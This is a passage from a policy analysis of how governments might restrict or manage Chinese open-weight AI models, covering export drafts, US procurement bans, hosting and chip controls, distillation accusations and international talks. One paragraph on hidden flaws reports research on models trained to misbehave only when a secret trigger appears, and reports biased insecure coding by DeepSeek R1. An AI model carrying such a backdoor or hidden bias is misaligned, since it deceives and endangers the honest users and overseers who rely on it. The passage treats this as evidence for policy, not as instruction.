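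He considers cyberattacks on Chinese interests a more plausible trigger. K3's weak hacking results may have reassured officials in July, but K3.1 Pro's results are less reassuring. The October draft already has separate entries for hacking. It would prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious code, and restrict AI tools for finding software flaws. If officials decided that these entries also covered general models with strong hacking skills, the draft could stop releases that it now seems to allow.

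The Zhipu engineer's argument depends on American models being stronger than Chinese ones. If a Chinese model took the lead, publishing it would give the United States a better model than its own. A larger supply of Chinese chips would also weaken the case for letting foreign companies run Chinese models.

Chinese companies may keep more models closed even without an order from Beijing. Zhipu kept its flagship closed in 2024, then opened it after DeepSeek's success with R1 persuaded the company that a free model could bring it fame and then paying customers. Li Zixuan, one of Zhipu's directors, also said that American customers would not trust a Chinese company's hosted service, so Zhipu had to offer open models to enter that market. ByteDance has kept its Doubao models closed. Chinese media reported in January 2026 that Alibaba's technical team wanted to publish weights in full, while managers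 cared more about income from the hosted service.

Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, written during the July talks, predicted that the earliest sign of a new policy would be how the main laboratories released their next models. Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed on 16 November, a month after the draft appeared, but it is unclear whether the new policy was the reason. The draft offers near-automatic permission for open releases, and Alibaba already had a commercial reason to sell access instead.

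## Rules for open models published abroad

A government can forbid its own companies to publish a model, but it cannot stop foreign companies from doing so or recall the weights afterwards. Most governments are in this position with the strongest open models, because most of those come from China. They can still make rules for businesses that distribute, run or use the models on their territory.

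### Where a rule can still take effect

Download sites are the most direct target. Hugging Face is an American company, so US officials could order it to delete listed models and block new copies, but other copies would remain on Chinese sites and private machines. A site can compare each upload with the digital fingerprints of forbidden files, but changing one weight out of trillions produces a different fingerprint. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* suggested that an outright ban could be nearly impossible to enforce.

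An American ban on downloads might also fail in court. Sharma (2026) doubts in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that such a ban would be lawful. One obstacle is that the 1977 law behind most US economic sanctions does not let a president block imports of "information or informational materials". In 2020 judges relied partly on that exception when they halted President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. It is unclear whether the exception covers model weights.

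Rules for cloud hosts would affect more of the use, because few customers own the servers that a model like Kimi K3 needs. A government could forbid hosts from offering a model, or require them to check customers' identities and watch for attacks. In 2025 the White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). No host could honestly give this guarantee, so the proposal would have worked much like a ban. Customers can get around a hosting rule by using a host in another country, or by renting an empty server and installing the weights themselves.

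Suppose that 1,000 businesses and ten criminal groups in a hypothetical country use a Chinese model, and that 900 of the businesses and four of the groups use it through local hosts. A ban on local hosting would cut off 90% of the businesses but only 40% of the criminal groups, which would also find a foreign host more quickly than the businesses would. Requiring local hosts to watch for attacks would target the same four groups and let the 900 businesses keep using the model.

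Developers need chips to train models, and users need them to run the largest ones. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies have rented such chips in other countries. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) reports that a US rule of November 2026 requires foreign data centres that serve companies in China, Russia and certain other countries to identify their end users. The rule also adds licensing requirements for chip sales to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, where the government sees a higher risk of diversion. Buyers can evade such controls through smuggling or front companies, and developers can learn to manage with fewer chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points out that the controls limited Chinese computing power but did not stop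 DeepSeek from developing competitive open models. Chip controls may delay or weaken future releases, but people can keep using the models they already have.

A government has the most control over its own purchases. It can keep a model off its computers and require its contractors to do the same. But the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, warned that a company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. An agency that bans DeepSeek might therefore still buy software that contains it. The agency could ask suppliers to list every model they use, but some suppliers would not know what their own suppliers had used.

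Rules for private businesses have the same weakness. A company can comply only if it knows which models it uses, and an inspector would have trouble finding a private copy on the company's servers.

### American measures against Chinese models

Every restriction Congress has enacted on Chinese models applies to the government's own purchasing, according to Sharma. Federal agencies have added similar limits, while broader measures remain proposals.

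| Measure | Whom it would bind | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems | Defence Department | Law since December 2025 |
| Bar defence contracts with listed Chinese companies | Defence Department | In force since 30 June 2026 |
| Ban DeepSeek from federal civilian IT systems | Civilian agencies | Ordered in October 2026 |
| Ban Chinese models or sanction their developers | American companies | Debated in July 2026, then shelved |
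| Ban contractors from using more Chinese models | Federal contractors | Proposed by Senator Cotton in July 2026 |
| Open-Source AI Leadership Act | Commerce Department | Passed a House subcommittee on 1 September 2026 |
| Make companies disclose their use of Chinese models | American companies | Under discussion in November 2026 |

The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies includes Alibaba and Baidu, according to Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026). Alibaba denied military ties and threatened to sue. Downloading Qwen for free involves no contract with Alibaba, so the ban on defense contracts by itself probably doesn't cover it. The October order more directly bans DeepSeek technology from the systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT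 Systems* (2026).

The launch of Kimi K3 in July 2026 revived proposals that officials had dropped the year before. Axios reported that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese developers on its Entity List and drafted supply-chain rules against Chinese open models. Two agencies also considered a public warning. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all of these plans, but some of those officials had left by the time K3 appeared.

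Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table". Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, thought it almost certain that the administration would list some Chinese companies. The administration backed off for the time being after Silicon Valley objected, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which cites the New York Times. August's framework for reviewing new models did not settle the matter, and Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that officials were still negotiating separately over the use of Chinese models.

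Adding Moonshot to the Entity List might not have kept Kimi out of the United States, because the list mainly restricts what others may supply to a listed company. Zhipu is already on it, yet Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack on its systems in July. A listing could still make American hosts wary of doing business with Moonshot.

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, wrote to the Commerce Secretary on 29 July. IANS's *US senator warns against Chinese AI models* (2026) quotes the letter. Cotton noted that the Pentagon already barred its contractors from using DeepSeek, and he wanted a government-wide ban on contractors' use of other Chinese models as well. His example was Cursor, a programming tool that large defence contractors use and that has an agent based on the Chinese model Kimi. He also asked for strict chip controls and more support for American open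 models. The October order is much narrower than his proposal, covering only DeepSeek and only civilian agencies.

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would not restrict anyone's use of a model. According to *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026), the Commerce Department would look for barriers to the use of American open models and try to address them. It would also publish assessments of leading models from adversary countries, covering data security, censorship, safeguards and help with weapons, and compare their cost and performance with those of American open models. This is the kind of process rule that Casper and colleagues favour when evidence is thin, but it would put the duty on the government instead of developers.

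The disclosure plan goes further and would require companies such as Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service, to say on their websites that they use Chinese models. Three people described the plan to Reuters, whose article The Jerusalem Post published as *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. It was unclear whether the idea had much support in the administration or would become a formal rule. The aim was to discourage companies from using the models without imposing restrictions that would anger industry or Beijing. Airbnb replied that it runs "overwhelmingly on US-origin models" and uses a few Chinese ones only through American service providers.

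### Four concerns, four remedies

American politicians often give several reasons at once for acting against Chinese models. Some of these reasons have more evidence behind them than others, and a measure that addresses one concern may not address another.

The first concern is misuse, which can happen with a capable open model from any country. The House Homeland Security Committee points to Zhipu's newest model. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own, about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release five months earlier. The committee also describes break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. If those reports are right, an open model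 contributed to the break-ins, but they don't establish that the attacker needed that model. An American ban on government use of DeepSeek would not help a South Korean bank, which would gain more from faster software repairs, shared warnings and hosts that watch for attackers.

Hidden flaws and bias mainly endanger a model's honest users. American developers have warned that models copied from theirs may censor subjects such as Tiananmen Square and lack protections against dangerous requests, according to The Edge Singapore. Those developers compete with the models they criticise. Cotton wrote that backdoors "may be embedded" in Chinese weights. This is a possibility rather than a finding, but a realistic one, because researchers have deliberately trained models to misbehave only when a secret trigger is present, and ordinary tests can miss this. The security company CrowdStrike found in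 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 wrote insecure code more often when a request mentioned subjects such as Tibet, but did not show that anyone had intended it.

Purchasing limits suit the concern that a foreign model may contain a bias or backdoor, because an agency can keep a doubtful model away from sensitive work while allowing it elsewhere. The limits should depend on tests of the particular model. Congress gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, $10 million for the 2026 financial year to evaluate Chinese models, according to The Star's *US lawmakers move to mandate first comprehensive review of China's AI capabilities* (2026). Running a Chinese model on American servers, as Airbnb does, keeps customers' data away from China but would not remove a bias or backdoor from the weights.

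The third concern is that Chinese companies copied American models by training on their answers. In September 2026 the NSA, FBI and cybersecurity agency CISA accused six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an industrial scale. The companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The joint accusation is substantial evidence that copying took place, but not of how much it helped. Uren quotes Dean Ball of OpenAI, which would benefit from blaming copying, as saying that copying could not explain away K3's performance.

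Closed developers can make copying harder by checking who opens accounts and looking for suspicious patterns of requests, and governments can punish the companies responsible. A bill proposed by Representative Bill Huizenga in April would have officials identify such companies and consider sanctions, according to Bloomberg's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026). The industry letter that Microsoft (2026) published also favoured targeted remedies for unlawful copying, but warned against general restrictions on distillation because developers routinely use it to improve their own models. Reuters reported that, as of 18 November, US officials had not punished any Chinese AI company over copying. Sanctions might deter further copying, but they would not reduce the danger from a model that has already been published.

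Commercial dependence is the hardest of the four to measure. The House committee compares Chinese models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American phone companies bought because it was cheap. According to Sharma, Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to remove that equipment from rural networks, the approved costs grew to $4.98 billion, and the work is still unfinished. But a company can keep a downloaded model forever without help from its developer. Sharma argues that dependence comes from needing the next release, and from the chips, cloud services and trained engineers that accumulate around one family of models. She considers this dependence shallow so far because moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days.

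Cotton cited an estimate that nearly 80% of American startups build on Chinese models. Even if accurate, the estimate does not show how many could easily switch. A disclosure rule would reveal who uses the models but not how much it would cost to replace them. An agency could learn more by asking important suppliers to run their products on a second model for a week and report what broke. A ban would end the dependence at once, but companies would have to pay to switch in order to avoid a cost they might never face.

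### Countries that rely on others' models

A country that trains none of the leading models has little influence over whether anyone publishes them. It can test them, choose which ones to use, and prepare for attackers who use them.

Singapore deliberately relies on several suppliers. Its national AI programme develops SEA-LION, a family of open models for Southeast Asian languages. Some versions are based on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, and one released in November 2025 is based on Alibaba's Qwen. The ASEAN Foundation uses SEA-LION in the chatbot on its regional learning platform, which Google's charity supports, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (2026). Sharma describes this mix of American and Chinese models as a sophisticated hedge against depending on either country.

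The hedge works because Singapore keeps its collection of regional texts and its tests in local languages, the parts that are hardest to buy. If Alibaba stopped publishing models, the programme could reuse the texts and tests but would have to repeat the fine-tuning on another model. It would still have to choose from the models that foreign companies released. If those companies all kept their best models closed, Singapore could continue using its existing versions, but they would fall further behind each year.

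Switching away from a foreign model is harder when the rest of the system comes from the same country. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. A country that chooses a Chinese model may depend on Chinese hardware and still have to consider how the United States will react.

Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence", in which a country works out where it depends on others, uses several suppliers and insists on technical standards that make switching easier. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* discusses a more ambitious idea, in which medium-sized powers would agree on common standards and pool their purchases to support an alternative to American and Chinese systems. The Brookings advice is more practical for a small country, which can follow it without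 waiting for others to agree.

Britain puts more effort into testing and warning, which it can do without power over Chinese developers. AISI tests models wherever they come from and publishes many of its results, and the National Cyber Security Centre tells organisations what attackers may soon be able to do.

Testing closed models gives the most useful warning. If open models are four to seven months behind at hacking and AISI publishes a worrying result about a closed model one month after launch, British organisations have about three to six months to repair their systems before an open model catches up. Testing the open model itself leaves little time for repairs, and in the case of Kimi K3.1 Pro it left none. The approach also relies on American companies letting AISI test their closed models, and on hospitals, councils and small firms acting on the warnings.

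### Whether governments have agreed on anything

Ministers from the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), whose members include the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, met in Chengdu on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot published K3's weights. The Chengdu Statement (APEC, 2026) encourages members to support open-source models "that employ strong security assurance through development and deployment". An APEC forum on AI repeated the sentence the next day.

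The wording suited both Beijing, which was promoting open models, and Washington, which was debating action against Chinese ones. The statement does not define "strong security assurance" or specify who should check for it. A government could cite the same sentence to support K3 for its openness or reject it for its lack of safeguards. The statement only encourages members to act and contains no commitment on releasing weights.

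Britain, the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and several others set up an international network of testing institutes in 2024. China is not a member. The institutes have run joint exercises to compare their methods, and AISI and CAISI showed with K3 that such cooperation can produce useful evidence quickly. But the network has no authority over developers and has announced no common rule on when a model's weights may be published. Özcan and colleagues also found no commonly adopted standards for that decision.

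The United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI, and their presidents met again in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. Neither meeting has led to a public commitment on model weights.

If both countries promised not to publish certain models, the promise would be easier to check than most arms agreements, because open weights are released in public. Agreeing on which models are too dangerous would be harder, since each government would have to trust the other's tests or share its own. Both governments also want their companies' open models to spread abroad, so neither has much reason to hold back first.

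A promise of advance notice would be a smaller commitment for both governments. Each could have its developers offer a model as a hosted service for a few weeks before publishing the weights, so that the other country's institute could test it. Moonshot already did a short version of this with K3, without a treaty.
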